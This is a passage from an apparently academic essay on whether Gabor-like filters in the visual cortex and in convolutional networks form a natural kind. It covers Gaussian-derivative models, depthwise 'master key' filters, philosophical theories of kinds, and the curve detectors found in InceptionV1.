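Phase is probably the most useful property for distinguishing Gabor functions from Gaussian derivatives. A Gaussian derivative is always even or odd, while a Gabor function can have any phase. Ringach's macaque cells clustered around the even and odd cases, as we would expect if their receptive fields were Gaussian derivatives. But earlier studies of cats found phases spread uniformly, and matching those would require mixtures of derivatives of different orders.

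Uniform light can also distinguish a derivative filter from a Gabor function. The weights of a derivative filter sum to exactly zero, so it doesn't respond to a uniform patch. An even Gabor function with nx = 0.3 responds to a uniform patch about a third as strongly as it does to a grating of its own frequency.

The descriptions also differ in how they relate a filter's shape to its orientation tuning. Lindeberg (2023), in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor models*, shows that the tuning of a Gaussian derivative depends only on its order and on how elongated it is. Suppose an experimenter turns a grating by θ from the preferred angle and finds the best spatial frequency again at each angle. For a derivative of order m that is κ times as wide along the stripes as across them, the response falls to

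(1 + κ² tan²θ)^(−m/2)

of its maximum. A round first derivative therefore reaches half its maximum at 60 degrees and a round second derivative at 45. The Gabor function has an extra degree of freedom, because its frequency can change while its envelope stays the same. With a round envelope, it reaches half its maximum at about 39 degrees if nx is 0.3 and at 22 degrees if nx is 0.5.

Experimenters have far more tuning curves than full maps of receptive fields, which should make this test easy, but elongation depends on which formula one fits. The second derivative closest to the round Gabor function with nx = 0.3 is about 1.3 times as wide along the stripes as across them, yet it reaches half its maximum at 38 degrees, almost the same as the Gabor function. The test therefore needs a measure of elongation that assumes neither formula.

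### Filters in depthwise networks

The most ambitious claims for the Gaussian family come from work on depthwise-separable networks. In an ordinary convolutional layer, each output combines the results of a separate spatial filter for every input channel. A depthwise-separable layer first applies one spatial filter to each channel, then mixes the channels at each pixel separately. For C channels and k × k kernels, this reduces the number of weights from k²C² to k²C + C². All the spatial filtering happens in the first step, so researchers can display deep filters as small pictures and find patterns in them that ordinary deep filters don't show.

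In *Unveiling the Unseen* (2024), Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues collected more than a million 7 × 7 filters from such networks. They subtracted each filter's mean, scaled the filter to unit length, and trained an autoencoder to compress each filter to a single number between 0 and 1 and then reconstruct the filter from that number. They decoded 500 evenly spaced numbers and labelled ten stretches of the resulting sequence of shapes by hand. They counted a filter as classified if its cosine dissimilarity from the closest of 10,000 decoded shapes was below 0.3.

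By this measure they classified over 95 per cent of the filters in ConvNeXtV2 and over 90 per cent in ConvNeXt, two modern convolutional designs. The share was about 80 per cent for two other designs and 57 per cent for ConvMixer. They describe the shapes as differences of Gaussians and their first and second derivatives.

The threshold is generous, because for filters with their means removed, a dissimilarity of 0.3 is a correlation of 0.7, so the closest shape may account for only half the variation in a filter's weights. Filters are also compared with the decoder's output, not with a formula. A high share therefore shows that most filters lie near a single curve of shapes, but the Gaussian interpretation of that curve rests mainly on how the shapes look. One common shape, a cross, has no accepted formula. Babaiee and colleagues found that the sum of two long Gaussians at right angles comes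 close but has too weak a centre. Crosses are the second most common group in ConvNeXtV2, and in its last convolutional layer they make up almost all of the most common patterns.

Chance can't explain the result for large kernels, though it could for small ones. If a filter's weights were random, a 3 × 3 filter would have a correlation above 0.8 with any given shape about once in 200 tries. For a 5 × 5 filter it would be about once in a million, and a 7 × 7 filter would reach 0.7 even less often. Trained filters are often smooth, which makes close matches more likely than they would be with random weights. The autoencoder fitted 3 × 3 filters poorly, so Babaiee and colleagues used a different clustering method for those and again found spots and first derivatives. Kernel size can also create shapes. Most networks with 5 × 5 kernels learned solid squares pushed into one corner, which don't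 appear in the 7 × 7 networks.

An experiment on ConvMixer suggests that starting weights matter too. After 50 passes through the training images, 57 per cent of its filters were classifiable when they started from random weights, compared with 96 per cent when they started as Gaussian shapes. The Gaussian start also raised accuracy from 66.4 to 69.0 per cent, in a single run. The filters evidently changed little from their Gaussian start, so a network can end up with such filters even if training didn't produce them.

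Babaiee and colleagues left out the first layer because its filters are already known to be Gabor-like. The filters they studied take the outputs of other filters as input, and the most common shapes, bright and dark spots, have no orientation.

### The eight "master key" filters

In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues later proposed that some sets of filters are general for visual data, and that depthwise filters tend towards them whatever the dataset, task or network design. They repeated Yosinski and colleagues' harder transfer test, from man-made objects to natural ones, with a ConvNeXt. When they copied and froze every layer's depthwise filters, accuracy stayed at 86.9 per cent. Shuffling the filters between layers lowered it only to 86.2 per cent.

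This result contrasts sharply with the losses Yosinski and colleagues found, but they froze all the weights in a copied layer, while this test left the weights that mix channels free to learn. With 384 channels and 7 × 7 kernels, the formula above gives 18,816 spatial weights and 147,456 mixing weights.

In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025) reduced the set to eight. They took 50 shapes from an autoencoder's decoder and replaced every filter in a trained ConvNeXtV2 with the closest version of one of them. Then they repeatedly removed the shape whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy held up until about eight were left. They searched again around the best ten and settled on eight. Four are differences between neighbouring pixels, shifted up, down, left or right of centre. Two are wider first derivatives, one horizontal and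 one vertical, and the last two are round.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet. In the third column, the eight shapes simply replace the learned filters. In the last column, the network trains with the eight shapes frozen.

| Network | Learned filters | Eight shapes, no retraining | Eight frozen shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 Pico | 79.7% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | 82.5% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
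| HorNet Tiny | 82.3% | 76.0% | 81.8% |

(The ConvNeXtV2 figures for learned filters in the table are without extra pretraining, which raises them to 80.3 and 82.9. The versions in the third column started from slightly higher figures, 80.3 and 83.0.)

The third column is the better evidence about what networks learn. Eight random shapes gave about 0.1 per cent in ConvNeXtV2, so the real filters must resemble the chosen eight fairly closely. The HorNet result is particularly good evidence because the search never used that network. The last column shows only that eight shapes are enough. Networks can do well with filters they would never have learned, as Chowers and Weiss found when they froze a random first layer in deep VGGs. A useful control would train these networks with eight frozen shapes that are equally smooth but not Gaussian.

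What counts as a version of a shape also matters. Babaiee and colleagues allow any "linear shift", so a filter matches the universal shape u if it is close to au + b for some numbers a and b. Multiplying by a changes the filter's strength and, if a is negative, swaps light and dark. Adding b changes every weight by the same amount. For example, suppose u is a 3 × 3 filter with 1 in the centre and 0 elsewhere. With a = 9/8 and b = −1/8, the centre stays at 1 and the other eight weights become −1/8. The original filter responds to uniform light and the new one doesn't, yet both count as the same universal filter.

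The factor a doesn't matter, because the mixing step that follows can rescale any filter's output. The constant b matters more, because adding a constant to every weight adds a multiple of the input's local average to the output. That average varies across the image, so a fixed bias term can't cancel it, although Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"*, suggest that the network's bias terms can compensate for b. The "eight filters" are therefore eight shapes, each with an adjustable response to the local average.

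### Modelling the eight filters

Lindeberg and colleagues fitted each of the eight filters with a formula from scale-space theory, adapted to a pixel grid. They modelled six as differences between pixels after Gaussian smoothing, one as a Gaussian, and one as a sharpening filter (a single bright pixel minus a multiple of the Laplacian of a Gaussian).

The fit is broadly good but, by their own account, far from perfect. The four shifted filters are off-centre by roughly 0.6 or 0.7 of a pixel, where the formula gives 0.5. One supposedly horizontal derivative also responds to vertical change, about 29 per cent as strongly. When the formulas replaced all the filters in a trained ConvNeXtV2 Tiny without retraining, accuracy was 65.7 per cent at best, compared with 76.7 per cent for the eight shapes themselves. When the formulas were frozen in place during training, accuracy was 82.5 per cent,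 compared with 82.8 per cent for the ordinary network. The rest of the network evidently adapts to small errors in shape, so the 82.5 per cent is weak evidence that the formulas are exact.

The filters are also tiny. The fitted Gaussian has a σ of about 0.6 pixels, which puts half of its weight on the centre pixel. At that size almost any small bump would fit about as well, so calling the filter Gaussian adds little beyond saying that its weight is concentrated on one pixel. The fit is similarly uninformative for the four shifted filters, which are little more than one pixel minus its neighbour.

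Lindeberg and colleagues assigned each of the network's 6,624 filters to the closest of the eight. They assigned 4,176 to the Gaussian, 915 to the sharpening filter, and only 23 per cent to one of the six derivatives. If this description of what recurs is right, it does not include orientation.

### Single filters or families?

So far we have considered separately whether each filter belongs to the kind. But first layers contain many filters that look like rotated copies of one another, and perhaps the whole set is what recurs.

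*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes many features of InceptionV1 as transformed versions of a basic feature. A set of filters is equivariant to rotation if rotating the image just passes each filter's response to another filter in the set. A fully connected network trained on images has to learn Gabor filters at different positions, angles and scales. A convolutional network applies each filter at every position, so it doesn't have to learn separate copies for each one, but its first layer still learns variants that differ in angle, scale and hue. In 2011, researchers had already built a sparse coding model from a single Gabor filter, moved, turned and resized, under the subtitle "one Gabor to rule them all". Olah and colleagues note that some families of filters in real networks have missing members and that the copies aren't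 always exact.

The network in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* has such a family in its first full layer. Of the 64 filters there, the 48 that Gabor functions fitted best had a mean correlation of 0.93 with their fits, and their orientations covered the range fairly evenly. An extra filtering stage before this layer had a single filter, which became a round centre-surround spot with a correlation of 0.94 with the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The researchers then froze these filters and trained a set of connections between them. Around the one filter they illustrate, the strongest connections followed its own orientation near the centre and curved away from it further out, as the edges in photographs do. The trained connections apparently reflect how members of the family relate to one another, which suggests that the family is more than a convenient way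 to sort the filters.

With Gaussian derivatives, a family can be very small. The derivative at any angle φ is

g_φ = cos φ gₓ + sin φ g_y

so an edge filter at 30 degrees is 0.87 times the vertical-edge filter plus 0.5 times the horizontal-edge one. Two filters are enough for every orientation. Second derivatives need three, and sharply tuned Gabor functions need more.

This may explain why the eight master key filters all line up with the pixel grid, while an ordinary first layer has filters at many angles. In ConvNeXt, the channels mix before the nonlinearity, so the network can add the outputs of a horizontal and a vertical filter to approximate a diagonal one. In AlexNet, the nonlinearity comes straight after each filter and removes the negative responses, so the sum no longer works. But Lindeberg and colleagues point out that depthwise filters act on different channels. The sum is therefore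 exact only if the two channels carry the same signal, and the argument applies to the population of filters rather than to any particular pair.

The members of the kind are probably individual filters rather than whole families of them, with full coverage of the orientations a further regularity that depends on the input containing contours at every angle. Animals reared among stripes have an incomplete range of orientations, but their remaining cells are no less Gabor-like, and Brito and Gerstner's single neuron learned a localised, oriented filter on its own. Treating the family as the unit would, however, explain why the first layers that Li and colleagues compared spanned nearly the same space even though some individual filters had no close match.

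### One kind, several kinds or a continuum

One option is to define a single broad kind whose members are localised, oriented and band-pass. This definition doesn't depend on a formula, so it doesn't matter that Gabor functions and Gaussian derivatives are nearly identical. It also fits the first layers of networks with wide kernels. But we can infer little about a filter's phase, number of stripes or size from its membership in this kind. The definition also excludes the round cells in V1 and most of the filters in ConvNeXt.

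Dividing the filters into narrower kinds, such as edges, bars and spots, would let us infer more about each filter. The even and odd clusters in Ringach's macaque data support such a division, as do the separate clusters Babaiee and colleagues saw when they plotted ConvNeXt filters by their first three principal components, without the autoencoder. The uniform distribution of phases in cats counts against it. The hand-labelled ranges of the autoencoder's one-number code aren't evidence either way, because any continuous range can be divided into ten parts and named.

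There may also be no natural boundaries, and researchers may simply divide a continuum where it suits them. Ringach's cells range from round blobs to several long stripes without an obvious gap, so researchers have to choose where to start calling a cell "oriented". Size also seems to vary continuously. When Lindeberg and colleagues let a network adjust the widths of its Gaussian filters, the widths averaged about 0.8 pixels, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

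V1 receptive fields are most naturally read as a continuum in shape and as narrower kinds in phase, at least in macaques. For first layers, the broad description is safest because nobody seems to have made the equivalent of Ringach's plot for a large collection of networks. Making one would mean fitting a Gabor function to every first-layer filter with a wide enough kernel, leaving phase and both widths free, and looking for gaps in the fitted values. Clusters at the even and odd phases would favour separate kinds for edges and bars, while a smooth spread from spots to stripes would make "Gabor-like" a convenient label for one end of a range.

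## Would being a consequence of image statistics stop them being a natural kind?

Even if the fitted filters fell into clean clusters, someone could still deny that the clusters are natural kinds, on the grounds that they only reflect the images. If a hundred people press different sorts of clay onto the same shell, every cast will have the same ridges, but the ridges are a fact about the shell. Applied to Gabor-like filters, the argument goes:

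1. The images that these systems take in fully explain why Gabor-like filters recur.
2. A kind of mechanism must owe its unity to something inside the mechanism.
3. Therefore, Gabor-like filters are not a kind of network mechanism.

The conclusion is fairly narrow. Even if the filters aren't a natural kind of mechanism, they could still be a natural kind of something else, such as code, and contours could still be a natural kind. The input premise (1) needs some repair, but most of the dispute concerns the unity premise (2), because philosophers disagree about what holds a kind together.

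### How much do the images explain?

The input premise is false as it stands, because image statistics explain the filters only together with some facts about the learner, such as how noisy its signals are and whether its learning rule favours heavy-tailed responses. Given the same photographs, PCA learns gratings that fill the patch, Karklin and Simoncelli's noisy model learns round filters, and Brito and Gerstner's neuron learns something like random noise if the sign of its learning rule is flipped. Linsker's cells develop stripes without any images.

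A weaker version still holds, in which the images explain why the filters recur for any learner in a very broad class. Favouring heavy-tailed outputs may be necessary for learning these filters, but it doesn't explain why they are oriented, since ICA favours such outputs just as much when it learns unoriented filters from sound.

This repair makes the unity premise harder to defend. If the successful learners all favour heavy tails, they do have something in common inside them, so the premise now has to require that the inner factor explain the details of the filters' shape. (For large classifiers, the common factor is still a conjecture.)

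### Essentialism

The usual definition of a natural kind, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), requires a grouping to reflect the structure of the world rather than human interests. It doesn't require that structure to lie inside the members. That requirement comes mostly from essentialism, the traditional account, which Brigandt's *Natural Kinds in Evolution and Systematics* reduces to two conditions. First, all members of the kind have the same characteristic properties, so universal generalisations hold of them. Second, an essence determines what belongs to the kind and explains those properties, as atomic structure explains how oxygen reacts.

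Gabor-like filters fail both conditions. They differ in phase, size and number of stripes, and the only properties they are sure to share are the three in their definition. A filter is also only a grid of weights, so nothing deeper inside it explains its stripes. For an essentialist, then, the filters are not a natural kind, for a reason close to the unity premise.

Essentialism rules out far too much. Brigandt points out that no internal feature of an organism can define its species, because other members may lack that feature or evolve a different one. Even gold fits essentialism badly, since according to Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, many of its properties depend on its mass number as well as its atomic number, and only a few isotopes last long enough to have most of them. If an argument against Gabor-like filters being a natural kind would also exclude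 tigers, we learn little about the filters from it.

An essentialist could drop the requirement that essences be internal, which Brigandt says was never part of the definition. The essence might then be a relation, such as having been learned from input with contours. That would explain the stripes better than anything inside the filter. But it would exclude Linsker's cells and hand-designed Gabor filters, however closely they resemble the learned ones. The filters would also still vary too much to meet the first condition.

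Some philosophers would also exclude AlexNet's filters because AlexNet is an artefact, but this objection applies poorly to them. It rests on a widely held view that kinds of artefact are not real kinds, because artefacts depend on human intentions and have no principle of activity of their own. Ferrario (2025) describes this view in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* and rejects it for AI systems. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose the size and number of AlexNet's filters, but nobody intended the stripes. The objection is stronger against hand-written Gabor filters, whose stripes are designed.

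### Boyd's clusters and outside causes

Richard Boyd first devised his account for philosophical kinds such as rationality and moral goodness, but his clearest example was biological species, whose members vary. A homeostatic property cluster consists of properties that tend to occur together and the causal processes that keep them together, which Boyd calls homeostatic mechanisms. No single property is required for membership. Brigandt warns against taking "homeostatic" too literally, because the properties can change.

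The mechanism that keeps a kind's members alike may lie outside them. Magnus (2011), in *Drakes, seadevils, and similarity fetishism*, quotes Boyd's phrase "both 'external' mechanisms and genetic transmission". Boyd's list of mechanisms for species includes interbreeding, which relates members to one another, and common selective factors, which belong to the environment. Two populations of fish may stay alike because they face the same predators, and this counts towards their being one kind.

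On Boyd's account, therefore, the unity premise is false. Images shape filters during learning much as a shared environment shapes organisms. The process is even homeostatic in a fairly literal sense, because ICA climbs towards a maximum, and if someone slightly disturbed a filter near that maximum, further learning would bring it back. After training, though, nothing maintains the filters in AlexNet, which stay the same because nobody changes the weights.

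A defender of the unity premise could reply that when outside causes produce a kind, they work through a common inner process. De Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, argues that a disease's pathophysiology, the process that goes wrong in the body, explains why its symptoms, prognosis and responses to treatment go together. Inhaling dust causes silicosis, for example, but silicosis is a single disease because of what the dust does to the lungs. Cortical cells and AlexNet's filters seem to share no process that specific, since the cortex changes its synapses and AlexNet follows the gradient of a classification error. This reply is probably the best case for the unity premise, but it adds a requirement that Boyd doesn't impose.

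A more serious problem for Boyd's account is deciding which mechanism counts. Carl Craver has argued that people can lump or split the same supposed kind depending on which mechanism they choose. Cortical cells, ICA filters and AlexNet's filters belong together if we group them by the source of their input, but not if we group them by learning process. Craver also sees a regress. To say that one kind of mechanism sustains all the members, we need to know when two mechanisms are of the same kind, which is the sort of question the account was supposed to answer.

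In his version of the account, Magnus argues that we should identify a kind by the scope of its mechanism and stop expecting all its members to look alike. Male and female mallards differ in plumage, but the same reproductive process requires and produces both. The process that produces AlexNet's striped filters also produces its blobs of colour, so by the same reasoning the kind would be first-layer filters learned from photographs. Gabor-like filters would be one variety within that kind, as drakes are among mallards, and many of its members would not be Gabor-like. Magnus allows a thing to belong to several kinds, so Gabor-like filters could also form a kind of their own.

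### Slater's clusters without mechanisms

Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, keeps Boyd's property clusters but drops the requirement that mechanisms maintain them. He argues that mechanisms aren't always necessary, because the properties of an up quark may go together simply because of a fundamental law. They aren't sufficient either, since a thermostat is a homeostatic mechanism, but a badly wired one won't keep a room at a steady temperature. On his view, inference depends on the cluster being stable, whatever makes it so.

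The stability he has in mind is "cliquish". If five friends go everywhere together, then seeing three of them in a shop is good evidence that the other two are nearby, even if none of them stays long. In Slater's notation, slightly simplified, a cluster K is stable if many of its smaller parts K₁, K₂, … satisfy

(K₁x ⇒ Kx) and (K₂x ⇒ Kx) and …

where ⇒ means "makes it probable that". Having some of the properties must make it likely that a thing has most of the rest. These links must also survive a range of changes in circumstances, and Slater lets each science decide how reliable they have to be.

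The three defining properties of a Gabor-like filter are not cliquish across all possible filters, because any two can occur without the third.

| Properties present | Property missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Localised and band-pass | Oriented | Centre-surround cell in the retina |
| Localised and oriented | Band-pass | Elongated bright bump with no dark flanks |
| Oriented and band-pass | Localised | Grating found by PCA |

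The cluster is much more stable if we consider only systems that learn from contours by a rule favouring heavy tails. Within that range, filters with all three properties still appear when we change the sparsity penalty, the species or the source of the contours. On Slater's account, Gabor-like filters are therefore a kind for the study of early vision, though a fairly weak one, because many filters in the same layers have only one or two of the properties. They are still a kind even though contours cause the cluster, and knowing the cause helps us predict when the properties will occur together.

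Philosophers who think every natural kind needs a cause object that a regularity without one could be luck. Slater discusses this objection using a fair roulette wheel that lands on red fifty times in a row and then fifty more times. After the first fifty spins, nobody was entitled to expect the streak to continue, even though it did. Slater can answer that the streak is not stable, since small changes to the spins would have broken it. The objection has little force against Gabor-like filters anyway, because image statistics provide a cause.

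A harder problem is that stability is easy to achieve. AlexNet's split between grey and coloured filters on its two graphics cards survived any change of starting weights, although it would have disappeared on a card with more memory. On Slater's account, "filters on the grey card" is less of a kind than "Gabor-like filters" only because fewer changes leave it intact. That may be right, but it makes being a natural kind a matter of degree, and the degree depends on which changes scientists in a field care about.

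### Khalidi's causal networks

Khalidi's account also does without homeostasis but is still causal. A kind has core properties that cause a range of derivative properties, usually with help from background conditions. Gold's atomic and mass numbers are core, while its colour, density and melting point are derivative. In a diagram with properties as points and causes as arrows, a natural kind is a point, or a small group of points, from which many arrows lead. The core properties can be extrinsic or functional, so Khalidi too would reject the unity premise.

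For Gabor-like filters, the core is the pattern of weights. When the input is a photograph, this pattern causes responses that are mostly near zero and occasionally very large. In InceptionV1, it also lets units in the next layer detect an edge regardless of which side is dark. Both effects are real, but the second depends on how the rest of the network is wired. Khalidi measures the strength of a kind by how many causal links it has and how reliable they are. Gabor-like filters have a modest number of moderately reliable links, far fewer than gold has.

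Someone who favours the deflationary argument can use Khalidi's account of kinds against the filters. The filters' orientation, locality and frequency tuning are effects of a common cause, the contours. Khalidi accepts that we can reliably infer one effect from another, but says that such inferences depend on the causal links from the common cause. Contours have causal links to cortical cells, ICA filters, AlexNet's filters and much else in vision. So if kinds are well-connected points in a causal network, contours are a better candidate than the filters.

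This is probably the strongest objection on any of the causal accounts, but it is weakened by Khalidi's discussion of etiological kinds, which scientists define mainly by their causal history. Sedimentary rock and meteorites are examples. Such a kind has many causes, even if it has few effects. "Filter learned from contours" would be a reasonable kind of this sort. Like Magnus's proposal, it would exclude filters that engineers wrote by hand, which share the shape but not the history.

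### Analogues and the problem of function

Brigandt approaches the question through biology's distinction between homologues and analogues. Homologues, such as the forelimbs of bats and birds, share many properties, while analogues, such as the wings of birds and insects, often share little beyond their function. Many philosophers conclude that analogues are merely functional kinds, not natural ones.

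Brigandt doesn't think there is a sharp line between the two. Money can be metal, paper or an electronic record, but economists can still generalise about how increasing its supply causes inflation. Predators hunt in very different ways, but ecologists can still generalise about their relations with prey. These generalisations concern how members relate to other things, so internal differences between members hardly matter. Brigandt thinks a grouping should be judged by what it lets a science infer and explain, and that counting shared properties is a poor way to judge this.

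This rejects the unity premise entirely, and it would be natural to classify Gabor-like filters as analogues, though odd ones. A bird's wing and a dragonfly's wing do the same job with different structures, whereas a simple cell and an AlexNet filter have similar receptive fields but may not do the same job.

The frozen-layer experiment is a problem for the functional reading. Deep VGGs classified CIFAR-10 as well with a random first layer as with a learned one, so they don't need learned filters there to recognize objects. The experiment has different implications for the two kinds of account Ferrario describes. Some define a component's function by its contribution to a larger system, and others by the history of selection and use that put it there.

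If a filter's function is what it contributes to the network, Gabor-like filters still have a function in a trained network, because the later layers have learned to use their output. But the later layers would have learned to use almost any other filters equally well, so filters have this function because they are in the first layer, regardless of whether they are Gabor-like.

If a filter's function depends on its history, gradient descent supplies something like selection, since it changes a weight only when the change reduces the error. But the energy profile was almost the same when the labels were random, which suggests that the process wasn't selecting for recognition. Reducing training error early on is a function of sorts, but it is too general to define a kind.

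Khalidi describes an imaginary factory that makes identical widgets on a billionaire's whim. The widgets share many properties, but only because the blueprint lists them, and they do nothing, so he considers them weak candidates for a natural kind. The filters of a deep VGG are uncomfortably similar to those widgets. However, the VGG kernels were only 3 pixels wide, and the shallower networks did need good filters, as did Yosinski and colleagues' network. The cortex may need them too, since filters that are wrong for the noise level require extra spikes in Karklin and Simoncelli's model. A functional kind could therefore include simple cells and AlexNet's filters but exclude those of a deep VGG. That grouping would not follow the similarities that first made people suspect a kind.

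### Explaining a filter without a mechanism

One could also accept the deflationary argument's conclusion but deny that it matters. Perhaps the best explanation of Gabor-like filters is not about mechanisms, and so they are not a kind of mechanism.

In 2014 the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta defended a position of this sort for V1. Mechanists such as David Kaplan and Carl Craver hold that a model in neuroscience explains something only if its parts correspond to parts of the real mechanism. By that standard, the Gabor function accurately summarises a receptive field but explains nothing, because no synapse or cell corresponds to σ or λ. Kaplan described models of this type as merely phenomenal.

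Chirimuuta replied that the Gabor model can still be used to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, which is a common test of a good explanation. If the shape of a receptive field efficiently encodes position and spatial frequency together, then we can ask how it should change when the demands on the code change. The answer doesn't depend on which cells or channels implement the code. Many biological arrangements could implement the same computation, and describing one of them in detail wouldn't explain why they all compute the same thing. She calls such explanations efficient coding explanations.

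If she is right, "Gabor-like filter" could be a kind of coding solution shared by cortex and software, whether or not the unity premise holds. That classification would fit these filters well, since the systems that share them differ in almost every physical respect.

A mechanist can reply that efficiency doesn't cause anything. An efficient code arises only if some process favours it, such as natural selection or learning, and that process is a mechanism. On this view, efficiency might explain why animals came to have such cells, and the wiring explains how the cells produce their responses, but the Gabor formula alone explains neither.

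For Gabor-like filters the mechanist's reply is stronger than usual, because the evidence for efficiency is weak. The uncertainty bound can't explain why real cells have so few stripes, Eichhorn and colleagues found that oriented filters remove hardly any extra redundancy, and AlexNet had no coding objective. Learning rules that favour heavy tails turn filters towards contours, and this explanation covers most cases. Like Chirimuuta's explanations, it ignores biological detail, and it lets us answer many what-if questions, including what happens when the contours disappear. But it involves a learning process, so a mechanist could accept it as the sketch of a mechanism.

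### What can we infer from a filter being Gabor-like?

On all of these accounts, a natural kind should support inference. Khalidi calls a predicate P projectible relative to another predicate Q if we can legitimately infer from "x is P" to "x is Q". We can infer that an emerald is green, but not that it is oval. He adds that the inference is empty if Q is part of what we meant by P. We therefore learn nothing by inferring that a Gabor-like filter prefers one orientation.

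The table gives some inferences that aren't empty.

| Inference from "this unit is Gabor-like" | How well does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Its responses to photographs have very heavy tails | Well, for ICA filters and AlexNet |
| It is largely insensitive to colour | Fairly well in AlexNet, with clear exceptions |
| The same layer has a partner with the opposite sign | Well in networks that discard negative responses |
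| Its phase is close to even or odd | In macaques, but apparently not in cats |
| It has a particular size or number of stripes | Poorly |
| It belongs to a network that learned to recognise objects | Poorly |

Knowing the image statistics might make these inferences redundant. If S stands for the image statistics, G for being Gabor-like and B for some further property, then G adds something only if

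P(B | G, S) > P(B | S)

Knowing that a particular filter is Gabor-like usually helps predict its other properties, even for someone who already knows the image statistics. Those statistics can at best predict what a layer will contain, not which unit is which. Suppose a first layer has 100 filters, 50 of them Gabor-like, and that 40 of the Gabor-like filters and 5 of the others are grey. Someone who knows the image statistics, and even these totals, can give a randomly chosen filter a 45 per cent chance of being grey. Learning that it is Gabor-like raises the chance to 80 per cent.

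For the layer as a whole, G adds less. If we know that a network with wide kernels learned successfully from photographs, we already expect it to contain Gabor-like filters, and finding them hardly changes our other predictions. But this is not a good reason to conclude that the filters are not a kind. Someone who knows a sample's atomic and mass numbers, and enough physics, learns nothing from hearing that it is gold. Knowing the underlying cause makes any kind term redundant, so redundancy of this sort can't separate real kinds from false ones.

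Inference from one type of system to another is more revealing. Biologists study mice partly because what they find often holds for other mammals, and Brigandt treats such inferences as a main reason to regard homologues as natural kinds. If physiologists discovered something new about simple cells, should we expect it to hold for AlexNet's filters?

Inferences from one system's filters to another's have had mixed success so far. The heavy-tailed responses of ICA filters also appeared in AlexNet, but V1's round blobs, its wide range of scales and its many cells that prefer corners to gratings had little or no counterpart among the early ICA filters. The successful inferences concern how a filter responds to contours, while the failed ones concern properties that also depend on noise, on how researchers prepared the images, or on connections elsewhere in the system. So an inference from a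 cortical cell to a network filter is reasonable when the property comes from the contours, and risky otherwise.

### Did the filters arise independently?

Separate origins matter because they are the nearest thing to a repeated experiment. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, discuss this in connection with Stephen Jay Gould's argument that the history of life would turn out very differently if it were rerun. Gould's critics point to convergent evolution. For example, dolphins and ichthyosaurs evolved flippers separately, which suggests that life in water would favour flippers in other histories too.

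Powell and Mariscal accept that convergence can support conclusions of this sort, but object to counting every case equally. If a trait keeps appearing within a group whose members develop in much the same way, their shared development may make the trait easy to evolve. The repetition is then weak evidence about what would happen in creatures built differently, and Gould could accept that it happens. Biologists often call this parallelism, and use "convergence" only when similar outside demands produce the same result from different starting points.

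The instances of Gabor-like filters differ in the same way.

| Pair of systems | What they share internally | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Two AlexNets with different starting weights | Design, objective and learning rule | Parallelism, in an extreme form |
| Cat V1 and macaque V1 | Probably inherited circuits and development | Probably homology |
| V1 and AlexNet | Small receptive fields and thresholds, partly by imitation | Mixed |
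| ICA and AlexNet | Weighted sums, perhaps a preference for heavy tails | Closest to convergence |

V1 and AlexNet are not fully independent. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima modelled his neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks, on Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells. Convolutional networks still have units that each take input from a small part of the image, weight and sum that input, and apply a threshold or a similar function. So engineers partly copied one of the three properties, locality, from the visual cortex. They didn't copy orientation or frequency tuning into AlexNet, whose weights started as random numbers.

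Sparse coding is linked to the cortex differently, because Olshausen and Field set out to explain simple cells, and an objective that produced checkerboards would have attracted much less attention. ICA is the cleaner case, because Bell and Sejnowski first published their version in 1995 as a way to separate mixed signals, such as several voices recorded together. When ICA was trained on whole patches of photographs, most of its filters were still local and oriented, although nothing forced them to be smaller than the patch.

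There are therefore far fewer independent instances than trained networks. Mammalian V1, unsupervised methods such as ICA, and classifiers trained by gradient descent are perhaps three partly independent origins. Birds and insects might add more if their orientation-selective cells turn out to be Gabor-like.

Treating the filters as a kind of network mechanism, in the sense of the unity premise, involves a trade-off. When the systems have less in common internally, the recurrence is more impressive, but more of it must be due to the images. If the systems share an inner cause, the filters have the unity the premise demands, but the instances are no longer independent and there are fewer of them to explain.

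The trade-off disappears if a kind may have an outside cause, as Boyd, Slater, Khalidi and Brigandt all allow. Convergence is then good evidence for the kind, because it shows that the cluster survives large changes in the learner, the type of stability Slater requires. But the filters would be a kind of learned response to contours, found in some networks and some brains, so "network mechanism" would be the wrong name for it. Finding them in a learner that shared neither AlexNet's design nor its training method would be much better evidence for such a kind than finding them in one more classifier trained on ImageNet, which would be very weak evidence.

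## What does this case tell us about features deeper in a network?

Olah and colleagues use Gabor filters as the first step in a larger argument. Most researchers accept that first layers learn these filters. If later layers also contain meaningful features, it would hardly be surprising for different networks to learn the same ones there too. And if networks share features in several successive layers, they would naturally connect them in the same ways. This argument extends from a few dozen filters to the whole network only if the first layer is representative of the others, and the explanation for Gabor-like filters suggests that it isn't.

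### Curves and changes of texture

Curve detectors are the best-studied example beyond the first layer. In InceptionV1, these units respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. At every point along a detector's preferred curve, simpler detectors that match the tangent there excite it, and detectors with the opposing orientation inhibit it. Olah and colleagues tested this interpretation of the weights by setting them all by hand, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the learned ones.

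High-low frequency detectors, a less intuitive feature, respond to fine detail on one side and a coarse or blurred pattern on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against an out-of-focus background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of them in one layer of InceptionV1 and traces them to two groups of units in the layer below, one tuned to fine patterns and one to coarse. Each detector adds the fine-pattern group's responses on one side and subtracts them on the other, and does the reverse with the coarse-pattern group. The next layer uses the result mainly to find object boundaries.

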